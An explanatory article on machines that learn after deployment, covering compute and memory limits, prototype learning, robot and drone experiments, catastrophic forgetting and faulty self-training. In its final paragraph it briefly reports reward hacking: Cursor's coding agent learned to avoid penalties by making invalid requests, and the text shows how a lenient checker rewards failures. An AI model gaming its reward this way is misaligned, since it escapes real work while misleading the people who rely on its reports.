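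Training on the same graphics processor that runs inference causes delays, because the processor can't interrupt a piece of work once it has started. In the simplest arrangement, inference and training alternate, so a new camera image may have to wait for a whole training step. Li measured the delays on a Jetson Orin board with a small image classifier. About one image in a thousand took more than 845 milliseconds. At 30 images a second, that would happen about twice a minute, and a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 23 metres in that time. Between 0.50% and 1.43% of the images missed their deadline, depending on the test and the deadline.

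Li's own system runs both jobs at once and divides training into short pieces. The longest an image can take is then

inference time + the longest single piece of training

If that exceeds the deadline, the system trains on fewer images at a time. With this method, the slowest 0.1% of images took 11 to 24 milliseconds, and almost none missed a 33-millisecond deadline, which is the time between images at 30 images per second.

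Training also has to fit into the time that inference leaves free. Li derives the shortest interval between training steps as

training time ÷ (1 − inference time ÷ time between images)

One of the more demanding methods took up to 628 milliseconds per step, about the time a camera takes to capture 19 images at 33.3 milliseconds each. If inference uses 10 of every 33.3 milliseconds, 70% of the processor's time is left, so the vehicle can complete such a step every 628 ÷ 0.7 = 897 milliseconds.

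Managing the processor well doesn't ensure that a system learns well. On one test with a stream of object photos, Li's system classified 42% of the images correctly, compared with 47% for a method that stopped inference while it trained. In a driving simulator, Li's system trained on at most about one image per second when the task was to label every pixel.

Reinforcement learning also usually needs memory for a large store of past experience to train on. With common default settings, this store takes 33 to 36 gigabytes for a simulated small self-driving car. The two boards Li considered have only 16 and 32 gigabytes, so training would run out of memory and crash. Shrinking the store prevents the crash but usually makes the robot learn more slowly or less well.

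The storage needed depends on the size of each experience. The simulated car stores 100,000 camera experiences at roughly 350 kilobytes each, or about 35 gigabytes in total. In a set of classic control problems, where the machine senses only a few positions and speeds, a million experiences fit in 0.4 gigabytes. The robot with the broken leg is closer to the second case, because its experience consists of joint angles, commands and gyroscope readings. Its network can also be small (the network that flew ten different quadrotors had only 2,084 weights), so memory is unlikely to stop it from learning to limp.

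### Learning once or repeatedly

If a machine learns while it isn't working, training doesn't compete with its other tasks for the processor. This is easy when the change happens only once, for example when a company installs a robot at a new site. The robot can train before its first shift, then delete the training data and freeze its model. Someone can also test it there before it starts work.

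Most practical work on tiny devices involves learning once. In 21 of the 27 cases that Pavan and colleagues tie to a specific use, the device learns once, and in the other six it keeps learning. Examples of learning once include a fan monitor that learns the normal vibration of its own fan and a gesture sensor that learns from scratch in 8 kilobytes of memory. Nano-drones have also learned to estimate a person's position from camera images in a new place. Another sensor on the drone supplies the right answers while it learns, so nobody has to label the images. A car could adjust to its cameras in the same way, using its lidar as the reference.

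Only two practical cases deal with steady drift, and both are sensor calibration. Repeated learning is more demanding because the learning software and its stored examples take up memory for the machine's whole life, even when no training is running. If the machine must also keep its old skills, it usually has to store old examples and mix them with the new ones to avoid the forgetting described later. It is also likely that nobody will be available to test later updates.

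### Learning from one example

The way to learn that takes the least computation needs no gradients. A frozen network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar images get similar embeddings. To learn a new category, the machine stores the embedding of one example as the category's prototype. It then assigns each later image to the category whose prototype is nearest to the image's embedding.

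If more examples arrive, the prototype becomes their average. Guedes, Apolinario and Frenkel (2026), in *Hypnos*, give the update rule as

new prototype = (c × old prototype + new embedding) ÷ (c + 1)

where c is the number of examples so far. With no earlier examples, c is zero, and the prototype is simply the new embedding.

This is closely related to training a last layer. For an embedding z and a prototype μ, the squared distance is

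|z − μ|² = |z|² − 2 z·μ + |μ|²

The first term is the same for every category, so it doesn't affect which prototype is nearest. The rest is a weighted sum of the numbers in z plus a constant, which is what a last layer computes. Storing a prototype therefore means writing one new row of weights directly, without many gradient steps. An engineer could also call the row a memory entry, since deleting it returns the machine to its earlier state. A prototype of 1,280 two-byte numbers takes 2.6 kilobytes.

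Suppose the car from the earlier example uses embeddings of only two numbers. Its prototype for no-entry signs, the average of the embeddings of many photos, is at (2, 2). Good photos of the new school-street symbol land around (6, 2). If the car's single photo of the symbol is good, the boundary between the two categories is the vertical line x = 4, halfway between the two points.

But suppose the car took its only photo at dusk, with a branch across the sign, and the photo landed at (3, 4). The boundary now runs diagonally, much closer to the no-entry signs. The table shows the distances for two later images, a slightly faded no-entry sign at (2, 3.5) and an ordinary photo of the new symbol at (5, 1).

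| Later image | Distance to no-entry prototype | To new prototype, good photo | To new prototype, bad photo | To the average of both photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faded no-entry sign | 1.50 | 4.27 | 1.12 | 2.55 |
| New symbol | 3.16 | 1.41 | 3.61 | 2.06 |

The car gets both images right after learning from the good photo, but both wrong after learning from the bad one. It mistakes the faded no-entry sign for the new symbol, and the new symbol for a no-entry sign. The first mistake is more worrying because the car recognised that sign correctly before it learned from the photo. Adding one good photo moves the prototype to (4.5, 3), and the car gets both images right again. An attacker who can choose the example can also control where the boundary between the two signs falls.

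Prototypes can't tell apart categories that the frozen network doesn't separate. If the network had learned to ignore the detail that distinguishes the new symbol, photos of that symbol would be placed at (2, 2) with the no-entry signs, and more examples wouldn't help. Unless the designer sets a maximum distance from a prototype, the car will also assign every image to some category, even images of signs it has never seen.

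### Prototypes by day and gradients by night

Guedes and colleagues at Delft University of Technology designed Hypnos for small battery-powered devices such as wearables. It combines both methods to overcome the limits of a frozen network. During the day, the device only updates prototypes and saves a compressed version of each example, taken from the fifteenth layer of its network, reducing the data from 31.3 kilobytes to 784 bytes. At night the charger, which has mains power and more memory, trains the layers above that point on a mix of new and old examples and sends the new weights back to the device.

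The test of Hypnos used video of 50 objects. The device sees 300 frames in a row of one object in one setting, which makes it likely to forget earlier objects. The table compares two versions of Hypnos with the most accurate and the fastest configurations of an earlier system that trains entirely on the device.

| System | Accuracy | Time per image on the device | Memory on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
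| Hypnos, 8-bit | 78.6% | 7.79 s | 4.4 MB |
| Hypnos, 16-bit | 81.6% | 10.54 s | 4.7 MB |
| Earlier system, most accurate | 75.2% | 8.4 s | 107 MB |
| Earlier system, fastest | 67.2% | 0.07 s | 6 MB |

Hypnos gained accuracy while moving the heavy computation from the device to the charger. The charger stores 7,000 compressed examples in about 5.5 megabytes. Over the whole test, it ran 741,000 training steps of 231 milliseconds each, which took nearly 48 hours, or about 1.5 seconds for each new image.

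No one has manufactured the chip. Guedes and colleagues ran the 8-bit design on a reconfigurable chip that imitates it, and used design software to estimate that a manufactured chip would draw 33.3 milliwatts and use 0.26 joules per image. The accuracy figure is for the complete system, including its nightly training, so it doesn't show how well the prototypes would do alone.

A car moving at 100 kilometres an hour would cover 216 metres in the 7.79 seconds that the device spends on one image. But a car has far more power available. The Jetson Orin Nano in the earlier comparison can draw 15 watts, about 450 times as much as the device. The daily schedule carries over more directly, since an electric robotaxi also spends hours at a charger. Its owner could use that time to test new weights on stored examples before the car drives again, a step that Hypnos leaves out.

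### The claims for brain-like chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain. They contain many simple units that work in parallel. These units usually have their own memory and exchange brief pulses, so a unit with no input uses little energy. BrainChip's Akida and Intel's Loihi 2 are well-known examples, and their supporters often cite on-chip learning as a main advantage.

BrainChip's founder, Peter van der Made, made the strongest claim for one-shot learning in cars in ITS Digest's *Automotive Systems Rely Heavily on AI and ML* (2021). He said it could train a chip "within a fraction of a second" and that the safety improvements "will be enormous", but he gave no test results.

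The speed is believable but not unique to these chips. A chip that learns this quickly from one example is learning a new label for features its network already computes, which takes little more than one forward pass. The Raspberry Pi with its inference chip took 6 milliseconds per image for a full training step on the last layer. Low power isn't unique to these chips either, since the 33.3-milliwatt estimate for Hypnos is for a conventional digital design.

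Van der Made also argued that waiting for the cloud could be fatal because a car at 110 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres in a second, though the correct distance is about 31 metres. This is a good argument for running inference on board, which driverless cars with frozen networks already do. It isn't an argument for learning on board unless the car has to learn something within that second.

Researchers outside the chip makers have produced little evidence. According to Guedes and colleagues, work on continual learning with neuromorphic chips has covered only small tasks with simple inputs. They found that even on conventional chips, online learning done entirely on the chip had gone no further than recognising 1,623 kinds of handwritten character, a much easier task than recognising unfamiliar objects on a wet road at night.

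### From a label to a manoeuvre

A more capable chip would still supply only a label. ITS Digest gives the example of a car that needs to distinguish a plastic bag ahead of it from a rock or an animal. The label helps because engineers have already given the car a response to each object. It can drive over the bag, steer around the rock and expect the animal to move.

A car might learn the label "mattress" from one photo, but the photo doesn't show how a mattress slides when a lorry hits it, or whether the car can safely drive over its edge. The driving software has no response for the new label, so the sensible choice is to treat the mattress as a solid obstacle, which a cautious car would have done without the label.

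One example is more useful when the car already has a suitable response. If its software has a rule for streets that close at certain hours, a person can link the school-street symbol to that rule and enter the times, and the car can obey the sign the next morning. But the car gets the sign's meaning from that person and the behaviour from the engineers who wrote the rule. Teaching a machine a new behaviour takes examples of that behaviour, such as the demonstrations people give to robots.

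In Waymo's school bus fault, the cars recognised the buses and stopped for them, but then drove on. The fault was in the cars' behaviour, so a new label would not have corrected it, however quickly a chip could learn the label.

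## What have machines learned in the real world, and how well?

Even if a vehicle's computer can train a network, the training is worth doing only if the vehicle then does its job better. Robot arms, drones and a walking robot have all improved through their own experience, some within an hour or two. There is much less evidence for cars, and it comes mostly from recorded data.

Recorded data, such as Waymo's replayed clips, is a weak test of a driving model because nothing in it reacts to what the model does. Researchers mostly compare the model's proposed path with the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the system's decisions move the machine, in simulation or in reality, and the system has to deal with the consequences.

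### Cars

People drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore, so a driving model trained in one city should struggle in the other. In *OEL-AD*, Jin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a model called SparseDrive on recorded drives from one city and running it on recordings from the other, with and without updates during the test.

The updates need no human labels. SparseDrive predicts where nearby road users will be a moment later, then detects where they actually are. The loss is the average squared distance between the predicted and detected positions of the 35 road users that matter most to the planned path. A gradient step then adjusts the parts of the network that detect objects and predict their movements.

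The system takes this step only when its plan is uncertain. SparseDrive proposes several paths, each with a probability p, and the system computes the entropy

H = −Σ p ln p

If one of three paths has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each, H is 0.39. If all three are equally likely, H is 1.10. The system updates the network whenever H exceeds a set threshold.

| Trained in → tested in | Path error after 3 s, frozen | Path error, updating | Collision rate, frozen | Collision rate, updating |
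|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore → Boston | 1.43 m | 1.36 m | 0.459% | 0.377% |
| Boston → Singapore | 1.85 m | 1.84 m | 0.797% | 0.753% |

The gains are small, and the object detection score hardly changed (from 0.2453 to 0.2454 in Boston). Jin and colleagues don't report how well a model trained in the test city would have done, so we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy the updates recovered. They ran the updates on a desktop graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and don't say how long each update took.

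The trigger and the error signal also miss some mistakes. A model that is confident but wrong has a low H, so it doesn't learn. If it fails to detect a pedestrian at both moments, it has no error to learn from.

A driver's reactions could supply a more independent signal. In *A Cloud-based Continual Learning System for Road Sign Classification in Autonomous Driving*, Davalas, Michail and colleagues imagined a car that watches what its driver does at each sign. They sorted about 1,900 photos of Belgian signs by the required response: stop, slow down or carry on. They trained a small network on the clean photos, then fed it those with odd angles, low light or graffiti. For stretches of at least 480 photos, only two of the three responses came up, much as a motorway has few stop signs.

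The study compared three arrangements. In the first, the network stayed frozen. In the second, the car trained it after every batch of photos, using the driver's reaction as the label. In the third, the car stored photos on which the driver and the network disagreed and sent them to the cloud when disagreements became common. There, a larger network labelled the photos, and a copy of the car's smaller network trained on a mix of them and the clean photos before being sent back to the car.

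The cloud setup did best on clean and poor photos. The network trained in the car forgot responses that had not come up lately. The cloud setup still worked well when the simulated driver wrongly ignored signs 15% of the time, because it used the driver's reactions only to choose photos, not to label them.

However, the comparison favours the cloud in two ways. The large network had already trained on the full set of photos, so it could already recognise the signs it had to label, an advantage it would not have with a new symbol. The cloud copy also practised on old photos while the car's network didn't, though a car could store old photos too. The experiment is therefore better evidence for practising on old examples than for training in the cloud. It involved no car, road or real driver, and the researchers assumed that the software could read the driver's reactions almost perfectly, although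 drivers brake for many reasons besides signs.

Stanford University researchers tested a real car, a Volkswagen GTI nicknamed Niki, but it did not learn while it drove. They trained its network beforehand on recorded driving from an icy track near the Arctic Circle and from Thunderhill Raceway in California, as the lead researcher explains in Spielberg (2022), *IROS 2022 Spielberg Invited Talk*. A March 2019 TechCentral story, headlined "This autonomous car learns from its mistakes", instead described the car skidding around the Arctic track and storing what it learned.

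The network predicts the car's motion from a short sequence of its recent movements and commands, so nobody has to estimate the friction separately. Rapid Motor Adaptation works the same way. A conventional physics model fitted to both surfaces at once did worst, because one average set of parameters suits neither.

In the closed-loop test at Thunderhill, Niki's lap times matched those of Shelley, an Audi whose controller had information about the course and conditions in advance, and both were close to those of a skilled amateur racing driver. Later the team used a planner that predicted the results of possible controls with the network and chose the best. According to Spielberg, the car then raced on ice while staying within 20 centimetres of its intended path. *Leveraging learning for vehicle control at the limits of handling*, a Stanford thesis on this work, warns that such a planner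 treats the network's predictions as certain, so it can control the car badly where they are wrong.

Stanford News (2019) reported that the team hoped cars would handle more conditions as they collected more training data. In this kind of fleet learning, training happens between drives.

### Aircraft and drones

In the 2000s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project flew a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks that learned in flight, running on the aircraft's own computers. The flight software calculated how an undamaged aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick. The networks learned from the difference between that and the actual response, then added a correction to the ordinary controls.

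To simulate damage, the engineers locked one of the two moving tail surfaces, so that a command to raise the nose also rolled the aircraft. Test pilots then flew in formation with another aircraft, with and without the learning. Learning generally improved the response in pitch, but in roll the pilots tended to overcorrect and cause an oscillation. The networks were simple by today's standards, with weights that multiplied fixed combinations of flight measurements. They were closer to the 12 coefficients that Neural-Fly adjusts in wind than to a deep network that retrains itself.

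Recent drones can retrain a whole policy quickly. Xing and colleagues, whose drone learned to fly with a cut propeller, summarise two earlier systems. The first measures how real flight differs from the physics model, then refines the policy in about five seconds. Its hovering error was 81% lower than a conventional adaptive controller's. The second raised a drone's speed from 1.9 to 7.3 metres per second in about 100 seconds. Both systems learn one correction for the current conditions and must learn again when the conditions change.

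The newer system keeps what it learned about earlier conditions. It predicts the drone's motion as

next state = physics prediction + learned correction(state, command, z)

where z is a list of 12 numbers that a network computes from the last 0.4 seconds of flight. One value of z might correspond to a strong wind from the left, although nobody labels it that way. The researchers collect real flights and train the correction on them. They then draw many random values of z, each of which produces a plausible disturbance, and train the policy in simulation against all of them. When the drone flies again, z comes from its actual motion. Over repeated flights in changing wind, this loop cut the average distance from the path from 41 centimetres to 9.

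Xing and colleagues also compared several ways of coping with a large disturbance:

| Method | Hovering error | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from simulation, no adaptation | 122.8 cm | 136.3 cm |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation, fixed weights | 64.1 cm | 25.8 cm |
| Earlier system that relearns a correction | 10.5 cm | 13.7 cm |
| New system | 3.6 cm | 6.4 cm |

The path error with fixed weights was four times that of the new system. This is stronger evidence for learning from real flights than the rusting pendulum provides, because the comparison includes a network that adapts while its weights stay frozen.

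In Xing and colleagues' drone experiment, the policy and the training both ran on computers on the ground, so it isn't evidence for learning on board. A motion-capture system also measured the drone's position very accurately. They warn that a drone using its own sensors would get noisier estimates, and that the learning system could treat the noise as a change in the drone's behaviour and learn the wrong correction.

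### Robots that start from nothing

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) put an A1 robot on its back and let it learn to walk without a simulator, demonstrations or any earlier training. The method first learns a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will sense after each command. The policy then trains mostly on short sequences that the world model generates, thousands at a time, while the real robot keeps moving and supplying new data.

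The reward had five parts: being upright, having the hips, shoulders and knees in a standing position, and moving forwards. Each part counted only after the robot had largely achieved the ones before it. The robot rolled off its back within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after about an hour. An hour at 20 commands a second is 72,000 real training steps, compared with 1.2 billion simulated ones for Rapid Motor Adaptation. That older method copes with far more kinds of ground and load, though.

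The researchers then pushed the robot over with a large pole. Within ten minutes of further learning, it could withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones. This experiment comes closest to the case of the robot with a broken leg in the tunnel, but this robot's legs were undamaged and the result comes from a single training run. People also had to move the robot whenever it reached the edge of its practice area.

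The same method taught two robot arms to move objects between bins, using camera images and a reward for each successful grasp and transfer. One arm reached 2.5 objects a minute after eight hours, and a cheaper one reached 3.1 after ten hours, about as fast as a person operating it by remote control.

The cheaper arm stood near large windows and had trained after dark. When strong light fell across the scene at sunrise, its performance collapsed. It recovered after about five hours of further learning, which was faster than starting again. This is a rare example of a robot adapting to an ordinary change in its surroundings through further learning.

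### Learning with a person at the controls

Learning from scratch is too slow for precise work. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues had a person guide the robot as it learned. Their system, HIL-SERL, trained one or two arms at a time on tasks such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard, fitting a timing belt and assembling an IKEA shelf.

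For each job, a person first operated the robot and collected about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure to train a classifier that supplied the reward. The person then gave 20 to 30 demonstrations. During training, the person watched and took over with a 3D mouse when the robot got stuck. Corrections were frequent at first and fell to almost none as the policy improved.

The policy learned from an even mix of the person's data and the robot's own attempts. Training took 1 to 2.5 hours for most jobs and 6 hours for the timing belt. The finished policies succeeded in all 100 test trials on each job and in all 10 trials of completing the whole shelf. Policies that mostly imitated similar human data had an average success rate of 49.7%. The finished policies were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies.

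A machine that succeeds in all 100 trials could still have a failure rate of up to about 3%, which is fine for plugging in a memory card but far too high for a car at a crossing.

Luo and colleagues also tried removing the person's help on three jobs:

| Job | No demonstrations or corrections | 200 demonstrations, no corrections | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 0% | 48% | 100% |
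| Assembling a car dashboard | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Corrections were essential for the two jobs that need careful contact. The demonstrations were enough for flipping an object, which depends more on one well-timed movement. Researchers still rely on human demonstrations and corrections. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which is designed to make better use of each correction, begins every task with 20 successful demonstrations, and a person corrects the robot with a 3D mouse during training.

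### Learning small corrections to a frozen model

By 2026, many robots could start from a large pretrained model instead of from nothing. Such a model can often do most of a long task and then fail at one or two difficult steps. If a task has several steps that all have to succeed, the chance of completing it is roughly

p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Suppose a task has three steps, and a robot succeeds at them 80%, 40% and 30% of the time. It will complete the whole task about 10% of the time. Raising the success rates of the two weaker steps by 30 percentage points each would bring that to 34%.

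*From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes PARTS, a system built around this idea. The large model, π0.5, stays frozen after some initial training on demonstrations. For each step the model does poorly, a small network learns to correct its movements within fixed limits. When the robot sorts LEGO bricks, for example, the small network can change only how far the gripper opens, because the frozen model learned on bigger bricks and often doesn't close the gripper enough.

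People chose the weak steps and defined success. For LEGO, the robot had to lift a brick at least five centimetres and hold it for a second. Coding agents based on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra then wrote the programs that switch the correction on, check the result and reset the scene.

| Task | Frozen model | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a cable between routers, completed | 50% | 95% |
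| Sorting ten LEGO bricks, share sorted in time | 54% | 82% |
| Putting two earbuds in their case, completed | 10% | 40% |

The robot practiced for 29 minutes on the cable and 17 on the bricks, excluding resets and pauses for training. Each score comes from only 20 trials, but the rise from 10 successes to 19 on the cable is unlikely to be luck. Two other learning methods with the same practice time succeeded 65% and 70% of the time.

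A third method updated the weights of π0.5 itself, and the success rate on the cable fell to 20%. The robot also got worse at unplugging the cable, which it had done reliably before. Su and colleagues tested the method without the human corrections it normally uses, so it may do better with them. Still, the result resembles the earlier case in which fine-tuning π0 on a few dozen attempts made it worse.

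PARTS needs people mainly for physical resets. The robot can put a LEGO brick back on the table by itself, but it can't pull a seated earbud out of its case or fetch one from the floor. People also checked the rewards for the earbud task, because an earbud resting on the case looks much like one in its slot.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, reduced the need for resets by letting the robot practise whatever the last attempt made possible. Their system, FIND, has eight tasks in four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer. After each attempt, a vision-language model looks at the table and identifies which tasks are possible. The system then chooses among them with a weight of

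weight = 1 − recent success rate

with a small minimum so that it never drops a task entirely. If three tasks are possible and the robot's recent success rates on them are 90%, 50% and 20%, the weights are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The system would choose the hardest task 57% of the time and the easiest 7%.

The vision-language model also supplies the reward by comparing photos from before and after the attempt. In a test on 100 pairs of photos, the chosen model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, matched people's judgments every time. Learning works much as in PARTS, with a frozen π0.5 and a small correction network. The robot uses the correction only when a critic network estimates that it will work better than the original movement by a set margin.

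Across five training runs, average success on the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%, as judged by people. In a six-hour session, the robot made 456 attempts and a person had to rearrange the scene 30 times. In 21 of those cases, an object had landed in an awkward position. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. The robot depended on a model that runs on OpenAI's servers, so it couldn't have practised this way without a network connection.

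Neither system tests each new set of corrections before the robot uses it. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a system, ROBO-COP, that retrains a robot's policy during deployment and adopts the new version only if it passes a check. Over ten simulated tasks, its success rate was 9.0 percentage points higher than with a frozen policy, while retraining on a fixed schedule without checks gained only one point. ROBO-COP rejected 5 of 12 new versions, and when the researchers forced a real robot to use a rejected one, the robot performed worse.

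### On board, unattended, or neither

The table below compares the main experiments. The results column shows how learning did against a frozen version, where the researchers tested one.

| Experiment | Result | Real experience used | Source of the error signal | Where the training ran | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-15 | Better pitch response, oscillation in roll | Test flights | Expected against actual response | On board | Flew the aircraft |
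| Stanford Volkswagen | Matched a car with a tuned controller | Recorded drives | Measured motion | Off the car, before the test | Collected the drives |
| OEL-AD | Path error 1.43 → 1.36 m in Boston | Recorded drives only | The model's own later detections | Desktop graphics card | Nothing during the test |
| Traffic signs | Cloud training beat frozen and in-car training | Photos only | Large network, prompted by a simulated driver | Simulated cloud and car | Sorted the photos |
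| DayDreamer, walking | No skill → walking | 1 hour | Formula using body sensors | One graphics processor | Moved the robot at the edge of its area |
| HIL-SERL | 100%, against 49.7% for imitation | Mostly 1 to 2.5 hours | Image classifier | Desktop graphics card | Demonstrated, corrected and often reset |
| Xing and colleagues' drone | Path error 41 → 9 cm | Repeated flights | Motion capture | Ground computer | Ran the flights |
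| PARTS, cable | 50% → 95% | 29 minutes | Automatic checker | Not specified | Chose the weak step and reset the scene |
| FIND | 55% → 71.9% | 6 hours in one run | Vision-language model | Desktop graphics card | Rearranged the scene 30 times |

Only the F-15 clearly trained its networks on a computer that it carried, and it did so about two decades ago. HIL-SERL uses an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card, for the computation that Luo and colleagues call "onboard". The card can draw 450 watts, 30 times the power of the Jetson Orin Nano that many small robots carry. This matters little for an arm bolted to a bench, which can use a computer under the table. For a drone or a walking robot, the training would have to use much less computing power or run on a remote computer over a radio link.

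Every experiment with a physical machine involved a person in some role, and the need for corrections has fallen faster than the need for resets. HIL-SERL needed an operator to steer the robot. In PARTS and FIND, nobody had to steer, and software supplied most or all of the rewards. But someone still had to rearrange the table for FIND's robot about once every 12 minutes.

The longest unattended stretch that any of these researchers report is the 48 minutes in FIND. DayDreamer's arms may have gone longer, since one trained for ten hours and its object hung on a string to keep the object from getting stuck in a corner. But Wu and colleagues don't report how often anyone stepped in. They note that many hours of learning wear out a robot's hardware, which a person may then have to repair.

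## What goes wrong when a machine keeps learning?

Most of the robots that learned from experience did so for a few hours with a person nearby. A machine that learns for months has much more time to go wrong, often with nobody watching.

### New skills that overwrite old ones

A network keeps all its skills in the same weights, so training it on a new task can ruin an old one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a robot's gripper has a single weight, w, that sets how hard it squeezes. Glass bottles need a squeeze of 2 and paper cups need 1, so the losses are

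bottle loss = (w − 2)²

cup loss = (w − 1)²

The robot learned bottles first, so w is 2. It then trains only on cups. The gradient of the cup loss is 2(w − 1), so with a learning rate of 0.25, each step halves the distance between w and 1.

| Steps on cups | w | Cup loss | Bottle loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1.125 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

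Every step improves the robot's performance on cups. It has no bottles in front of it, so nothing in its data reveals the damage.

One remedy is to mix stored bottle examples into the training, as the cloud system for traffic signs did with old photos. With equal numbers of bottles and cups, w settles at 1.5, which is too weak for a bottle and too strong for a cup. Another remedy, called elastic weight consolidation, is to penalise changes to weights that mattered for old tasks. It also produces a compromise here. The robot does better with more weights. Suppose it has nine others, all starting at zero, that take effect only when it sees a cup. The squeeze on a cup is now the sum of ten weights, and that sum has to fall by 1. The gradient is the same for all ten, so each falls by 0.1. The shared weight ends at 1.9, and the bottle loss is only 0.01.

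Large networks have some of this slack. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Sony AI and several universities, trained a 7-billion-weight vision-language-action model on a simulated robot arm. The model learned manipulation tasks one after another by reinforcement learning from its own attempts, and could not practise earlier tasks or see data from them. The researchers trained only a LoRA add-on, kept the original weights frozen, and added no special protection against forgetting.

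On one set of tasks, average success rose from 57% to 81%, and the robot lost only 0.3 percentage points on tasks it had already learned. Training on all the tasks at once reached 86%. Hu and colleagues then removed one ingredient at a time:

| Version | Final success | Points lost on tasks already learned | Success on tasks it never trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 81.2% | 0.3 | 57.1% |
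| Supervised training instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9% | 78.7 | 1.1% |
| All weights trainable, no LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 | 0% |
| Small network with 12 million weights | 13.1% | 11.4 | 0% |

The small network's loss of 11.4 points looks mild only because it excludes any skill lost before the robot learned each task. By the time the robot reached the later tasks, the network had already lost most of its skill on them.

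Hu and colleagues give three reasons for the result. First, reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts changes the likelihood of actions it already sometimes takes, while supervised training can force it towards actions it would almost never take. Second, LoRA stops any one layer from changing drastically. Third, in the large network, the changes needed for a new task mostly don't affect old skills. On a scale from 0 to 1, they measured this interference at 0.02 for the large network and 0.16 for the small one.

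The recipe needs far more practice than most real robots get. Training used about 50,000 attempts, while FIND's robot made 456 in six hours. At that rate, 50,000 attempts would take about 27 days nonstop. *Robots That Adapt to New Tasks* (2026), a summary from DeepLearning.AI, also notes that Hu and colleagues combined the rival methods with LoRA and the same reinforcement learning. The rival methods weren't designed for that combination and might do better when used as intended.

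*Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*, an account by Kanan, Mundt and colleagues of a research seminar held in October 2025, lists when size alone is enough as an open question. At the seminar, Kanan argued that researchers should maximise the competence a model retains and transfers for each unit of computing, rather than minimise forgetting. That may suit a model that writes text, but an average can hide the loss that matters. A car that learns ten new signs but forgets the stop sign has improved on average, yet it is less safe.

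### Networks that stop learning

Long training can also leave a network less able to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024 by training a network on a long series of small tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of photo apart. Although the tasks didn't get harder, the network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a simple linear model's.

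Part of the cause is that many units in a network output max(0, s), where s is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. If training pushes s below zero for every input, the unit always outputs zero. Its gradient is also zero, so training can't revive it, and the network in effect gets smaller. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a tiny share of the least useful units to new random weights. This keeps the network able to learn, but it doesn't protect old skills, because a unit that looks useless in July may be needed to recognise snow in winter.

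Protecting a model against forgetting can make learning harder. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the model with elastic weight consolidation gained 9 points over the same tasks, while the unprotected model gained 24. The unprotected model also kept its skills over 30 tasks, but that is too few to rule out the decline that Dohare and colleagues saw over 2,000. Both problems matter for a machine that is supposed to learn for years, but they matter little for a robot that learns once at a new site and then freezes its model.

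### Learning from its own mistakes

A machine without labels can train on its own guesses. Suppose a car sees a dirty stop sign and thinks it is more likely to be a speed-limit sign, with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ)

where s is an adjustable score. If s is 0.4, p is 60%. The car treats its best guess as the right answer and takes gradient steps towards it. With a learning rate of 1, each step adds 1 − p to the score, and p goes from 60% to 69%, 75%, 80%, 83% and 85%. After five steps the car is much surer of the wrong answer, although it has received no new information.

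In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts its weights to unlabelled inputs as they arrive. A common method trains the model to lower its entropy, the same measure of uncertainty that OEL-AD used to decide when to update a driving model. But a model can reach the lowest possible entropy by confidently putting every image into the same category, which makes it useless.

Press, Schneider and colleagues measured this collapse in their 2023 paper *RDumb* by running the leading methods on very long streams of photos with slowly changing distortions. All but one of the methods, including some designed to prevent collapse, eventually did worse than the same kind of network with no adaptation. Resetting the network to its original weights at regular intervals did as well as the best earlier methods or better.

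A reset limits the damage but also discards whatever the machine learned correctly. It is better to get the error signal from outside the model being trained, for example from a larger network, as in AdaptAV, or from a second sensor.

### Risky practice and bad teachers

Some lessons require the machine to do something badly or dangerously. To measure how well its tyres grip a wet road, a car has to brake or turn hard enough for them to start slipping. According to the review *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), an informative action may make performance worse now and decisions better later. The review adds that many adaptive controllers follow their commands well without constant test movements, and can do so even if they never find the true value of every parameter.

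Test aircraft can practise at a safe height. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) reports flights from Learn-to-Fly, a NASA project in which an aircraft builds a model of its own dynamics in the air. On one flight, the engineers deliberately made a remotely piloted aircraft less stable in roll. It rolled back and forth at first, then navigated as expected once the system had updated its model. The pilot took off in the stable configuration, switched to the unstable one only at test altitude, and flew it by hand before switching back to land. A car in traffic has no similar margin for error, so it should do its risky practice in simulation or on a test track.

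Rewards can also mislead a learner, as when Cursor's coding agent found that it could avoid penalties by making invalid requests. Small errors in a reward matter most when the machine is still bad at its job. Suppose a robot succeeds 10% of the time and its automatic checker passes 5% of failures. In 100 attempts, the checker rewards the 10 successes and about 4.5 failures, so nearly a third of the attempts the robot learns to repeat are failures. If a dirty lens makes the checker pass 20% of failures, the share rises to almost two thirds. Developers can compare the checker with a second sensor or have people review a sample of its decisions, but a machine working alone rarely has either.

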